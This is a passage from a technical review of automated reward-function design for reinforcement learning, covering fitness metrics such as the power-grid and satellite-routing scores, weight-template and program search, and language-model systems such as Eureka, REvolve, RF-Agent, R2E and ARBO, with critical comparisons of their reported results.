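The power-grid score that Li and colleagues use comes from a series of competitions run by RTE, the company that manages the French transmission network. Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, describe three costs: energy lost in the lines, the agent's interventions, and electricity that customers don't receive after a blackout. Money puts all three on one scale. In the version that Li and colleagues set out, with all energies in megawatt-hours, the cost of a scenario is

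$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{h} p_t\,(\text{losses}_t + \text{redispatch}_t + \text{curtailment}_t) \;+\; \bar{p}\sum_{t=h+1}^{H} D_t$$

The scenario has $H = 8{,}064$ five-minute steps (four weeks), and the grid stays up until step $h$. Redispatch is energy that generators produce above or below their original schedule, and the curtailment term charges for increases in the renewable power that the agent holds back. $D_t$ is the demand that goes unmet after a blackout. $p_t$ is the price of the most expensive generator running at the time, and $\bar{p}$ is the price of the most expensive generator on the grid.

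The organisers then convert the cost to a score. An immediate blackout scores −100, doing nothing scores 0, a reference run that finishes safely scores 80, and an idealised run with minimal losses scores 100. Scores for costs in between are linearly interpolated. Fitness is the average score over 16 scenarios.

This metric does well on several tests. It can separate candidates that all fail in the end, because an agent that keeps the grid up for three weeks scores higher than one that manages two. Li and colleagues replay the same 16 scenarios for every candidate, which removes one source of noise. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that entrants in the 2020 competition could train on any reward they liked, but the organisers ran the submitted agents on their own server and scored them on 24 hidden weeks. An entrant's reward could therefore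 affect the score only through the agent's behaviour.

The prices act as the weights. A megawatt-hour that never reaches a customer costs about as much as one that the agent adds to or removes from a generator's schedule, at least when expensive plants are running. A hospital or a factory would probably put a different price on undelivered power. Serré and colleagues also list the safety of people and equipment among the competition's aims, but safety has no cost term of its own.

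They write that an agent that finishes a scenario will always beat one that doesn't, because blackouts cost far more than anything else. That is true of an early blackout, but the formula doesn't guarantee it for a late one. A blackout in the final hour adds only one of the scenario's 672 hours of demand to the cost. An agent that finished but redispatched an extra 0.15% of demand on average could cost as much. If finishing is supposed to come first, the metric should include a separate penalty for not finishing.

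People accept this number because the organisers have the authority to set it, and the organisers have changed it. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that the score in the first competition rewarded spare capacity on the lines. Scoring code from RTE (2023) uses default weights of 0.6 for operating cost, 0.25 for the "assistant confidence" score and 0.15 for the use of new renewable sources. A reward function that wins under one version of the score may not win under another, so results should always be reported with the version used.

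### Three measures of a satellite network

Network engineers have several well-defined measures, and the difficulty is choosing one. Casas, da Fonseca and Astudillo (2026), in *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks*, simulated 140 satellites that pass blocks of data between ground stations. Each satellite is an agent that chooses the next hop. They report three measures:

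- *Goodput* is the amount of data that reaches its destination per second.
- *Delay* is the average time from the creation of a block to its arrival.
- *Path stretch* is the number of hops a block takes, divided by the number on the shortest path.

All three take little compute, but none measures the whole outcome by itself. A block that never arrives has no arrival time, so a policy could lower its average delay by losing the blocks that are hardest to deliver. Path stretch penalizes a detour even when the detour avoids a queue. Goodput is the safest single choice, but a slow network could still score well on it if enough data got through.

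Casas and colleagues compared reward functions after training runs of 0.2 simulated seconds, and stopped searching as soon as a candidate's goodput beat that of an expert's reward function. Two language models each found one by the third attempt. The researchers then trained new agents for one second and tested them for 12 seconds while the satellites moved. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

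| Reward function | Goodput (Mbps) | Delay (ms) | Path stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 1,452 ± 132 | 85.7 ± 2.4 | 1.46 ± 0.07 |
| From GPT-5.4 | 1,324 ± 237 | 88.4 ± 2.3 | 1.57 ± 0.09 |
| From Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,410 ± 133 | 85.1 ± 3.0 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |

Both rewards had beaten the expert's on goodput during the search, and both fell below it here. Goodput over 0.2 seconds may be a poor guide to goodput over 12 seconds, but noise could also explain the reversal. The gap between the expert's reward and the one from Claude Opus 4.6 is 42 Mbps, while runs with the same reward vary by about 130 Mbps. Around 80 runs with each reward would be needed to make that gap twice its standard error. The test for noise would have shown this before the search began, and a designer could then have used longer training runs, more seeds or a larger required margin.

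### Is the metric as hard to write as the reward?

Hazra and colleagues raise what they call a chicken-and-egg dilemma for the whole approach. A search needs a good fitness measure, but anyone who can write one could arguably write an effective reward function just as easily. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues make the milder claim that the metric is "not necessarily simpler" to design than the reward.

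The usual reply is that recognising success is often easier than guiding a learner to it. A metric can look at the end of a run and ignore how the agent got there, while a reward has to guide a beginner along the way. Hazra and colleagues' own three tasks show how much the difference between the two can vary:

| Task | What the metric uses | What the expert's reward uses |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | Whether the door opened, and how soon | Distance from palm to handle, hinge angle, joint speeds, bonuses at three stages of opening |
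| Running | Forward speed, and whether the humanoid fell | Forward speed, a bonus for each upright step, a penalty for effort |
| Driving | Speed, distance from the intended line, collisions | Speed, distance from the intended line, distance to obstacles ahead, smoothness of steering |

The reply is convincing for the door. Anyone can tell whether a door is open, but writing the reward requires working out how a hand opens one. The two-handed tasks also support the reply, since each success flag is a single line of code but Li and colleagues found it nearly useless as a reward.

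Experts with a good metric also do not always write a good reward. The benchmarks Ma and colleagues used came with success measures and dense rewards, the latter written by reinforcement learning researchers. Rewards from *Eureka* matched or beat the researchers' rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

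Hazra and colleagues, who raise this objection, also report some evidence against it. When they ran their search with the hand-written metrics instead of human feedback, new human judges rated the resulting agents above those trained on the experts' rewards in all three tasks. Two of those expert rewards came ready-made from a software library, so the comparison is weaker evidence about what experts could achieve if they designed rewards freely. But even with the faults described above, the metrics were good enough for the search to find better rewards than the ones available.

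In driving, however, the metric and the reward are nearly the same thing. Driving well depends on every moment of the run, so a metric has to grade speed and position throughout, just as a reward does. A designer who has written such a metric has already done most of the work of writing a reward, including choosing the weights, and the metric is dense enough to train on directly. A search may still improve on it, but the result will have the same omissions as the metric.

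The reply also assumes that people can write a formula for whatever they can recognise. This was true in car racing while each agent had the track to itself, because lap time measured how well it had done. With other cars on the track, the aim becomes something like winning with good sportsmanship, which Ma, Subramanian and colleagues say most people would recognise but few could quantify. The designer can still judge a race by watching it, but has no metric to give the search.

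## Writing and varying candidate reward functions

Once a designer trusts the metric, they have to decide which reward functions to include in the search. Varying only the weights in a fixed formula keeps the search simple, but the formula may leave out something the agent needs. If any program is allowed, good reward functions exist among the candidates, but nearly all programs are useless as rewards, so the designer needs a way to generate ones that are likely to be useful.

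### Tuning the weights of a fixed template

In the narrowest useful space, an expert chooses the terms of the reward and the search sets only their weights:

$$R_\theta(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i\, r_i(s,a)$$

Each $r_i$ is a quantity that the simulator can compute at every step, and $\theta_i$ is its weight. Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*, used templates like this for a small wheeled robot that finds its way with a noisy laser scanner. In one task the robot has to reach a point several metres away without hitting anything, and the metric is whether it arrives. The template has six terms, and the search settled on these weights:

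| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | −0.446 |
| Distance | −(distance to the goal) | 0.333 |
| Collision | 1 on a collision, otherwise 0 | −0.120 |
| Turning | −(turning speed) | 0.153 |
| Clearance | Distance to the nearest obstacle | 0.671 |
| Arrival | 1 at the goal, otherwise 0 | 16.081 |

The search trained 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, for about 12 hours each. The first 100 had random reward weights. An evolutionary optimiser then drew new sets of weights from a bell-shaped distribution, which it repeatedly shifted and reshaped towards the sets that had scored well. A second search kept the winning reward and varied the size of the neural networks. Chiang and colleagues put the training time at 12 days.

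The resulting agent scored 0.90 on the metric in its training environment, while an agent with a hand-tuned reward scored 0.54. In three larger office buildings that neither agent had seen, the gap was smaller, with 89% for the first agent and 86.5% for the second. The second agent kept switching between driving forwards and backwards, which lengthened its paths. Training allowed less time than the tests in the buildings, so this agent may often have run out of time on the way during training.

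A person would be unlikely to choose the weights in the table. The penalty for a collision is about a quarter of the penalty for a single time step. A robot that stands still two metres from the goal and two metres from the nearest wall earns 0.23 per step, so in 70 steps, or 14 seconds, it earns as much as it would for arriving. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly might therefore never arrive. The search only evaluated agents trained on this reward for five million steps, and those agents drove to the goal.

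In the other task the robot follows a path marked by waypoints, and the metric is the share of waypoints it reaches. The search set the collision weight at −34, nearly 300 times as large as in the first task, so a weight found this way is weak evidence of how much the term matters to anyone. Chiang and colleagues also let the search set the distance at which a waypoint counts as reached, and agents followed paths well only after this change. But their printed formula for the metric uses the same distance, so a candidate could raise its score by increasing that distance. This breaks the rule that a candidate must not be able to alter its own score. The search settled on 37 centimetres, so it does not seem to have exploited this much.

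Faust and colleagues applied the method to four tasks with three simulated bodies, and tuned three or four weights for each task. One term rewards speed or height, and the others cover effort, hard impacts and survival. Each search used up to 1,000 agents. The largest gain was on the running humanoid, which travelled 489% farther than after a search that kept the standard reward and tuned learning settings such as the learning rate. Gains on the simpler tasks were much smaller.

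They ran every search with two standard learning algorithms, SAC and PPO. For the humanoid, with distance as the metric, the best weights were:

| Term | With SAC | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Effort | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Impact | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| Survival | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Speed has nearly three times the weight of impact with SAC, but less than a quarter of impact's weight with PPO. Some of this difference may be chance, since very different weights can score about the same. But the body, task and metric are identical in both columns, so a designer who changes the learning algorithm should expect to tune the weights again.

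A template can't produce a program that crashes, and a person can quickly see what it covers, but an expert must already know the right terms. When Faust and colleagues trained humanoid agents to get up from the floor and scored them by height, none stood up fully. Many got stuck at heights of about 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, which probably correspond to stages like sitting up or rising to one knee. The template has no term for, say, getting the feet under the body, and changing the weights can't add one.

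### Evolving small programs

A search over programs can construct its own reward terms. On the grid with food and water, the exhaustive search assigned a value to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst and ignored the agent's location. If the reward can also depend on location, there are 144 values to set, and with nine options for each, there are about $10^{137}$ possible reward functions. Instead of a table of values, Niekum used a short program that takes the state as input and returns the reward, and evolved such programs with a system called PushGP.

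A Push program is a sequence of inputs, constants and instructions. Inputs and constants go onto a stack, and an instruction takes what it needs from the top and puts back its result. For example, the sequence

`thirsty, 0.04, multiply, hungry, add, negate`

computes −(hungry + 0.04 × thirsty), where each input is 1 or 0. Mutation might replace 0.04 with another number or with the agent's horizontal position. Crossover splices a piece of one program into another. An instruction that finds too few numbers on the stack does nothing, so almost any splice still runs. This matters because the changes are random, and in an ordinary programming language most random changes produce an error.

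Niekum scored each program by the number of steps that agents spent fed, over lives with food and water in different corners. With hunger and thirst as inputs, evolution found a better reward than the exhaustive search had, because it could use any number, while the exhaustive search was limited to a list. When the inputs also included the agent's two coordinates, evolution did worse than without them until about the tenth generation, and then slightly better. Food and water are always in corners, so a reward that depends on position can be useful even when the agent doesn't know which corners they are in. Niekum then added two or four random integers from 0 to 4 as inputs. These slowed evolution relatively little, which suggests that it can separate relevant variables from irrelevant ones by itself.

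In their longer article, Niekum and colleagues found that searched rewards improved only slightly on the ordinary reward when the world stayed the same, and improved on it more when the world changed during the agent's life or when that life was short. This fits the food-box experiment, where a searched reward helped most when the boxes were empty for half the agent's life.

Random variation needs many trials, which is practical on a grid of 36 squares but much less so on the two-handed robot tasks, where each candidate takes far longer to train. Genetic programming also does nothing to make early guesses sensible. One remedy is to give the search better building blocks. *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) composes rewards from ready-made elements and uses the scores of the resulting agents to train the model that composes them, so its proposals improve over time.

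### Code from a language model

A language model can guess well from the start because it has learned from a great deal of code and text about physical tasks. *Eureka*, by Ma and colleagues, became the model for most later systems. It works as follows:

1. A script extracts the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, and leaves out any existing reward. The prompt contains this code, a short description of the task and some general advice, such as to return each component of the reward separately.
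2. The language model writes 16 reward functions, each without seeing the others.
3. The inner loop trains an agent on each one that runs, and the task metric scores the agents.
4. A program takes the best candidate of the round and writes a text summary of its training. The summary lists the values of every component and of the metric at regular intervals, with the maximum, mean and minimum of each.
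5. The next prompt includes the best candidate's code and this summary, and the model writes 16 new versions.

The five-round search uses at most 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran it five times for each task, so each task took at most 400 training runs.

A batch of 16 programs makes it likely that at least one will run. Even if 70% of the model's programs failed to run, the chance that all 16 would fail is $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3%. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one program in the first batch ran.

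The model gets a text summary because a single score doesn't show what is wrong with a reward function. The prompt tells the model how to read the figures. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function. If a component's value hardly changes during training, the agent cannot improve it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should shrink it.

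### One reward function and three edits

Ma and colleagues print an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. Let $\delta$ be the mismatch between the object's orientation and the target, from 0 to 1, let $d$ be the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, and let $\omega$ be the object's speed of rotation. The first draft is

$$R = e^{-20\delta} + d$$

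and after several edits it becomes

$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30\delta} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,P(\omega), \qquad P(\omega) = \begin{cases} e^{-5(\omega-0.5)} & \text{if } \omega > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The example contains three types of edit:

| Edit | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a constant | $e^{-20\delta}$ | $e^{-30\delta}$ | At $\delta = 0.1$ the term falls from 0.14 to 0.05, so the object must be closer to the target to earn much |
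| Change the form of a term | $d$ | $e^{-10d}$ | The term is largest when a fingertip touches the object and can't exceed 1 |
| Add a term | None | $-0.2\,P(\omega)$ | Rotation faster than 0.5 now has a cost |

A weight search could have made only the first kind of edit, and only if the constant had been one of its adjustable numbers. The second edit corrects a sign error. As printed, the first draft rewards the agent more the further the fingertips are from the object.

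The new penalty is also flawed, because it is largest just above the threshold and then fades. At a speed of 1.5 it is less than 1% of its peak. It is labeled in the code as a penalty on angular velocity, but an object that spins fast enough receives almost no penalty. This may even have helped, since the hand has to turn the object. Selection by fitness removes such oddities only when they lower the score. A designer who wants to know what a generated reward function does has to work through its formulas, because component names can be misleading.

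### What Eureka achieved in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4 on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 with two robot hands. They compared its rewards with those that came with the benchmarks. For the Isaac Gym tasks, whose metrics have different units, they used a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{score when trained on the metric}}{|\,\text{expert's score} - \text{score when trained on the metric}\,|}$$

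On the normalised scale, training on the metric itself scores 0 and the expert's reward normally scores 1. Ma and colleagues report that *Eureka* beat the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks (24 of 29), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 24 seem to include some ties. Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' on most Isaac Gym tasks, and the correlation was weaker on harder tasks. A few correlated negatively and still trained much better agents.

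When the summary included the metric's values but not the reward's components, the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, and by more on the more complex bodies. So the model used the details of training to make its edits.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether revising helped. They had the model write 32 first drafts and took the best, which matches the total number of drafts in two rounds of 16. On both sets of tasks, this did worse than two rounds with a revision in between.

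Ma and colleagues also compared free-form code with a template. In *Language to Rewards*, an earlier system, the model builds a reward by choosing from a fixed list of terms. They made that list resemble the expert's own terms. The template did about as well as *Eureka* on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complex ones. On those it was worse even than *Eureka*'s first round, when both had used the same number of candidates. However, their version gave all terms equal weight, so the result is stronger evidence against an untuned template than against templates in general.

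A designer who already has a reward function can use it in place of the first round's output. Ma and colleagues did this with expert-written rewards on several two-handed tasks. The search produced a better reward than either the expert's or the one *Eureka* had found from scratch, even when the expert's reward was poor.

*Eureka* also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. The search found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and an agent trained on that task first. With the same reward, the agent then trained on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin, and it learned to spin the pen many times in a row. An agent that trained on the sequence from the start did not complete a single spin. The reward function was good enough only when the agent practiced random orientations before the sequence.

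These figures come from GPT-4, a language model from early 2023 whose training data ended in September 2021. The benchmarks came out around then or later, so Ma and colleagues thought it unlikely that the model had seen much about the tasks. That argument doesn't hold for newer models, because the benchmarks, the expert rewards and *Eureka*'s own rewards have been public for years. A recent model that beats the expert on these tasks may partly be recalling a published answer. Comparisons between search methods that use the same model are safer, since all the methods have access to whatever the model memorized.

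Later systems changed how earlier candidates are kept and reused, which state variables reward functions may read, and how the model writes and revises its candidates. *Eureka* carries forward the best candidate of the latest round even if an earlier round produced a better one. Hazra and colleagues instead keep populations of candidates, Gao and colleagues arrange them in a tree, and Li, Tan and Wang let an agent choose which ones to consult. *Eureka* also lets the model use any part of the simulator's state. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) keeps a table of how often candidates have used each state variable and how well those candidates did, and uses it to decide which variables the next reward functions may read.

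### Separating structure from weights

A language model is good at suggesting that a reward should include the distance to a handle. It has less information for choosing between a weight of 0.3 and a weight of 3, and in *Eureka* each new guess at a weight requires a training run. *R\** (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides the work. (R\* here is the name of the system, not the optimal reward function of the reward design problem.) One part of the system evolves the structure of the reward, meaning its components and their form. The language model carries out mutation, and crossover swaps whole components between reward functions. A component is a complete piece of code with one purpose, so it is more likely to work in a new reward function than an arbitrary stretch of code.

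The other part adjusts the numbers without training new agents. The language model writes five small programs, called critics, each of which compares two short segments of recorded behaviour and labels one as better. The system keeps a comparison when at least three of the five agree. (With only two possible answers, three of five always agree, so this filters out doubtful cases only if a critic can also call a tie.) It then fits the reward's parameters to these labels. The usual way to do this models the probability that segment $A$ is better than segment $B$ as

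$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B))}}$$

where $R_\theta(A)$ is the total reward that the candidate gives to segment $A$ with parameters $\theta$. If the critics preferred $A$ and the reward function gives $B$ the higher total, the fit moves the parameters until the order reverses. This calculation has a gradient, so ordinary optimisation can do in moments what the outer loop could only do by trial and error.

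On eight manipulation tasks from the same two benchmarks, agents trained on these rewards learned faster and reached higher final success than agents trained on *Eureka*'s. The labels may be a weak point, because the critics come from the same language model as the reward. If the model is wrong about how a hand opens a bottle, all five critics may well make the same mistake, and fitting the weights to their labels will reproduce it in the reward.

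*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang et al., 2025) also separates the components from their weights, but it tunes the weights by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose each new one. This resembles the search of Faust and colleagues, except that a language model writes the template instead of an expert.

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) evolves the reward components themselves. The system keeps a pool of named components and builds each reward function as a weighted sum of some of them. After each round, the language model may add, delete or replace components, or revise their code. Components from the successful candidates then go back into the pool. If every candidate in a round scores too far below the best score so far, the system restores the previous pool, so one bad round can't remove a good component.

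The weights in this system combine the model's assessment with evidence from training. Liu and colleagues calculate the correlation between each component's value and the metric during the training run, allowing for a delay, and give more weight to components that correlate more closely. This needs no extra training runs, but a correlation doesn't show that a component helped the agent learn. A component that measures how far a door has opened will rise with success whether or not it helped, while a bonus for reaching the handle may level off long before the first success and look useless.

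Across 17 tasks, the system outperformed strong competing methods by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation. Its scores also varied less between rounds than those of *Eureka* or Gao and colleagues' tree search.

### Giving each call a different job

In *Eureka*, all 16 calls in a round have the same prompt, and the candidates differ only because the model's output is partly random. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, give the calls one of three sets of instructions instead:

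- An *Explorer* call receives the best reward function so far and another good one, and must propose terms that neither contains.
- A *Guardian* call receives only the best one and makes cautious repairs, such as smoothing a term or rebalancing the weights.
- An *Evolver* call receives two good reward functions and combines them, with some changes.

The good reward functions come from a pool of the five best so far. The first round has no roles. The second uses 12 Explorer calls and two calls for each of the other roles. The balance then shifts until the fifth and last round, which uses eight Guardian calls, eight Evolver calls and no Explorer calls.

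The roles seem to produce different kinds of candidate. On a task in which a robot hand turns an object, agents trained on Explorer candidates averaged a score of 4.9, with a wide spread, while those trained on Guardian candidates averaged 18.8 and those trained on Evolver candidates 17.7. Explorers can still be useful despite their low average. On a task that requires two hands to lift a pot, every candidate in the first round scored zero, and an Explorer call produced the first reward function that worked. Cautious repairs were very unlikely to produce one, because no candidate was yet worth repairing.

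Chang and colleagues compared their system with three others on six Isaac Gym tasks, using the language model Qwen3-Max and the same budget for each. The table gives average normalised scores, calculated from the results they print for each task:

| Method | All six tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *Eureka* | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| *REvolve*, automated version | 1.97 | 1.19 |
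| *RF-Agent* | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| *R2E* | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The average reported for *REvolve*, 1.85, doesn't match its reported task scores. Most of the difference between methods comes from one task, opening a cabinet. The expert's reward opened it in only 12% of attempts and the reward from *R2E* opened it every time, which gives *R2E* a normalised score of 8.1 on that task. Without the cabinet, the order stays the same but the gaps are much smaller. Each figure comes from five training runs. The lead of *R2E* over the next-best method is more than twice its standard error for the cabinet, the running ant and one of the two robot hands, so it passes the previous section's test for noise on those tasks. On the other three, the lead could be luck.

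*Eureka* did worse than the expert on the other robot hand in this comparison, with 4.9 consecutive successes to the expert's 6.9. In 2023 it had matched or beaten the expert on every Isaac Gym task. However, it ran five searches per task then, and Chang and colleagues seem to have allowed one.

They also tested eight two-handed tasks, and *R2E* had the highest average success rate on all of them. It reached 90% on the one that involves pulling the cap off a pen.

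The roles alone may not explain the gain. When Chang and colleagues kept the three roles but used almost equal numbers of each in every round, success with the pen fell to 73%. On three Isaac Gym tasks, this fixed version did about as well as *RF-Agent*, which has no roles:

| Task | *RF-Agent* | *R2E*, fixed numbers | *R2E*, shifting numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running ant | 6.7 | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Opening a cabinet | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
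| Turning an object in the hand | 20.4 | 20.7 | 23.4 |

So on these tasks the advantage came from exploring in the early rounds and making repairs in the later ones. A designer could try this with any search by changing the instructions between rounds.

The experiments also support the earlier finding that revising candidates over several rounds works better than sampling more of them at once. With the pen, 16 candidates written in a single round led to 39% success, while 20 candidates over five rounds led to 60%. Forty candidates over five rounds led to 75%, compared with 65% for 48 over three. The order was the same for the ant and for the hand that turns an object.

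## Selecting candidates and budgeting the training runs

After each round, a search has a batch of trained policies and must choose which reward functions to build on. *Eureka* keeps the best candidate of the latest round and drops the other 15. This is easy to implement, but every discarded candidate required a full training run, and one of them may contain a useful term that the winner lacks. Later systems keep more candidates and differ in how they choose which ones to show the language model next.

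### Several populations

Hazra and colleagues designed *REvolve* to avoid the premature convergence they expected from keeping only the best. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions. The inner loop trains a policy on each, and the search assigns each candidate at random to one of 13 sub-populations, called islands.
2. For each of the 16 candidates in the next round, the search chooses between mutation and crossover with equal probability.
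3. It draws an island by lottery, with better odds for islands of high average fitness. From that island it draws one parent for mutation or two for crossover, with better odds for fitter candidates.
4. The language model receives the parents' code and feedback on their policies. In a mutation it changes one component of the reward, and in a crossover it combines the best components of both parents.
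5. The inner loop trains a policy on the child. The child joins its parents' island if its fitness is at least the island's average.
6. From time to time, candidates migrate between islands.

A candidate may join an island only if its fitness is at or above the island's average, so the average can never fall except through migration. Hazra and colleagues chose the average as the threshold, rather than the island's best score, to preserve variety.

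Thirteen islands are a lot for 16 candidates. If each candidate lands on a random island, only four or five islands start with the at least two members that crossover needs, and three or four start empty. Later rounds add members, but even if every candidate stayed, seven rounds of 16 would give an average of fewer than nine members per island.

On the driving task, Hazra and colleagues found that the full method, which uses both mutation and crossover, did best, followed by crossover alone and then mutation alone. This fits the idea that crossover combines improvements from different lineages, but they ran only two random seeds because of the cost.

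When *REvolve* and *Eureka* had the same number of training runs and both used the hand-written metrics as fitness, new human judges preferred the agents from *REvolve* on all three tasks. The leads were 118, 80 and 81 points on the Elo rating scale used in chess. A lead of 80 points corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons, and a lead of 118 points to about 66%.

### A tree of candidates

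In *RF-Agent*, Gao and colleagues arrange the candidates in a tree. Each node is a trained reward function, and its children are revisions of it. To choose what to revise, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child $c$ of the current node $p$ with the highest value of

$$U(c) = \frac{Q(c) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}} + v(c)\right)$$

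$Q(c)$ reflects the fitness of the candidate and its descendants, and $N$ counts how often the search has visited a node. The square root is a bonus for nodes the search has rarely visited. $v(c)$ comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to train an expert-level policy, which helps when all early candidates score near zero. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks over time, so the search gradually explores less.

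Suppose the search has visited a node 20 times, one of its children ten times and another twice. The square root is 0.78 for the first child and 1.74 for the second. Ignoring the model's estimates, the search picks the second child even if its normalised fitness is up to 0.39 lower than the first child's with $\lambda = 0.4$, or up to 0.10 lower with $\lambda = 0.1$.

When the search reaches a node without children, the language model writes several revisions of it. The prompts ask for five kinds of edit:

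- Add, remove or rewrite a component.
- Change the weights.
- Borrow components from high-scoring candidates elsewhere in the tree.
- Review the chain of revisions that led to this node and continue it.
- Write something unlike the candidates on other branches.

The inner loop trains a policy on each revision, and the search then moves each ancestor's $Q$ partway towards the $Q$ of its best child. A good descendant can therefore raise the $Q$ of a reward function that scored poorly, whereas *Eureka* would have dropped that function.

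Gao and colleagues compared the three methods on seven Isaac Gym tasks with 80 candidates each, and retrained the final rewards with five seeds. Opening the cabinet again dominates the averages, because the expert's reward barely improved on the metric there. The table gives the average normalised scores for the other six tasks, calculated from the results they print:

| Method | With GPT-4o-mini | With GPT-4o |
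|---|---|---|
| *Eureka* | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| *REvolve*, automated version | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| *RF-Agent* | 1.25 | 1.34 |

The tree search performed best with both models, but by a much smaller margin with the stronger one. Choosing *Eureka* or *REvolve* made little difference with either model. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the selection formula with simpler rules, including always expanding the best node. Each replacement did much worse on at least one of three tasks.

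### An agent that reads the whole record

A tree search keeps every candidate but includes only a few of them in its prompts. Li and colleagues examined a tree search with 128 candidates on a door-closing task and found that 79% of the candidates never appeared in a later prompt. Their own system, ARBO, the language-model agent introduced earlier, chooses what to read in the full record and in its own notes before it writes the next batch.

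Such an agent may keep refining its current best reward if left alone, so it follows a schedule of new designs in the first five rounds and refinements of the best one after that. After 20 rounds without an improvement, it returns to new designs for up to five rounds.

On ten two-handed tasks, Li and colleagues gave six methods 128 candidates each:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 |
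| *Eureka* | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve, a general system for evolving programs | 0.741 |
| *RF-Agent* | 0.707 |
| *REvolve*, automated version | 0.655 |
| *R\** | 0.640 |

Li and colleagues split the tasks into easy, medium and hard, and in each group ARBO did better after 64 candidates than any other method after 128. Removing the record of past candidates reduced the gain more than removing the agent's notes. On average, removing part of the system reduced the gain by 6% on traffic signals, where feedback is dense, and by 58% on the power grid, where it is sparse. The method also needs a capable model, because one without reasoning abilities produced almost no gain.

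### Why the rankings disagree

*REvolve* beat *Eureka* in Hazra and colleagues' experiments but lost to it by 0.137 in Li and colleagues'. A fourth comparison, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), tested six published methods in a common framework on up to 21 robot-control tasks. *REvolve* performed best overall, and the other five were hard to tell apart.

| Comparison | Tasks | Candidates per search | Model | Searches per task |
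|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazra and colleagues | 3 | 112 | GPT-4 Turbo | 2 |
| Gao and colleagues | 17 | 80 or 512 | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Not stated |
| Li and colleagues | 10 two-handed | 128 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Apparently 1 |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | 21 | 40 for most methods | Claude Opus 5 | 5 to 10 |

In all four, the team's own method came first. The last also introduced two new methods, which beat *REvolve*. How each team ranked other people's methods is probably more informative, and those rankings disagree on whether *Eureka* or *REvolve* is better.

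One reason is that the teams tested different versions of *REvolve*. Li and colleagues describe a version that draws parents from a single archive of up to 13 good candidates, so their result doesn't test separate islands. The benchmark study used three islands, because 13 islands would have left most with a single member. Li and colleagues also used batches of four, which gave *Eureka* 32 rounds of revision instead of its usual five.

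Chance is another reason. Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated searches, and two of the ten tasks account for more than half of the gap between *Eureka* and *REvolve*. On three others, *REvolve* was slightly ahead. *R\** reached 85% success on one catching task and zero on a similar-looking one, so one unlucky search can shift a ten-task average considerably.

A smaller budget may explain why *RF-Agent* did worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in Gao and colleagues'. On two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues gave it 512 candidates and found that it did much better than *Eureka*. Li and colleagues gave it 128, in groups of eight, so it could choose where to expand the tree only about 16 times.

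*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* has the most repeats, and its evidence for populations is weaker than its ranking suggests. When its team added two islands or a population of 16 to other methods, they found no clear benefit. *REvolve* also differs from *Eureka* in other ways there. For example, its prompt has a short summary of the environment in place of the full source code. Of the 30 design choices the team tested, four clearly helped:

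- Score the policy from the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward.
- Summarize the feedback for the language model.
- Use task success as fitness.
- Show the model the last four turns of the search.

The best method in the study, ERA-S, keeps a single reward function until another one beats it. It outperformed *REvolve* even on the tasks the team had not used to develop its recipe. A designer can therefore reasonably start by keeping only the best reward function and giving the model good feedback, then try a population or a tree if the search gets stuck. With a sparse metric and a strong model, an agent that reads the whole record is more promising, although only one team's results support this so far.

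### Tokens and training runs

These comparisons all count candidates, which ignores how much text the language model reads and writes to produce each one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured this amount in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) across 600 runs of three evolutionary systems. A candidate from an evolutionary search took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens because the prompt contains earlier programs, while a program written from the task description alone took 4,000 to 6,000.

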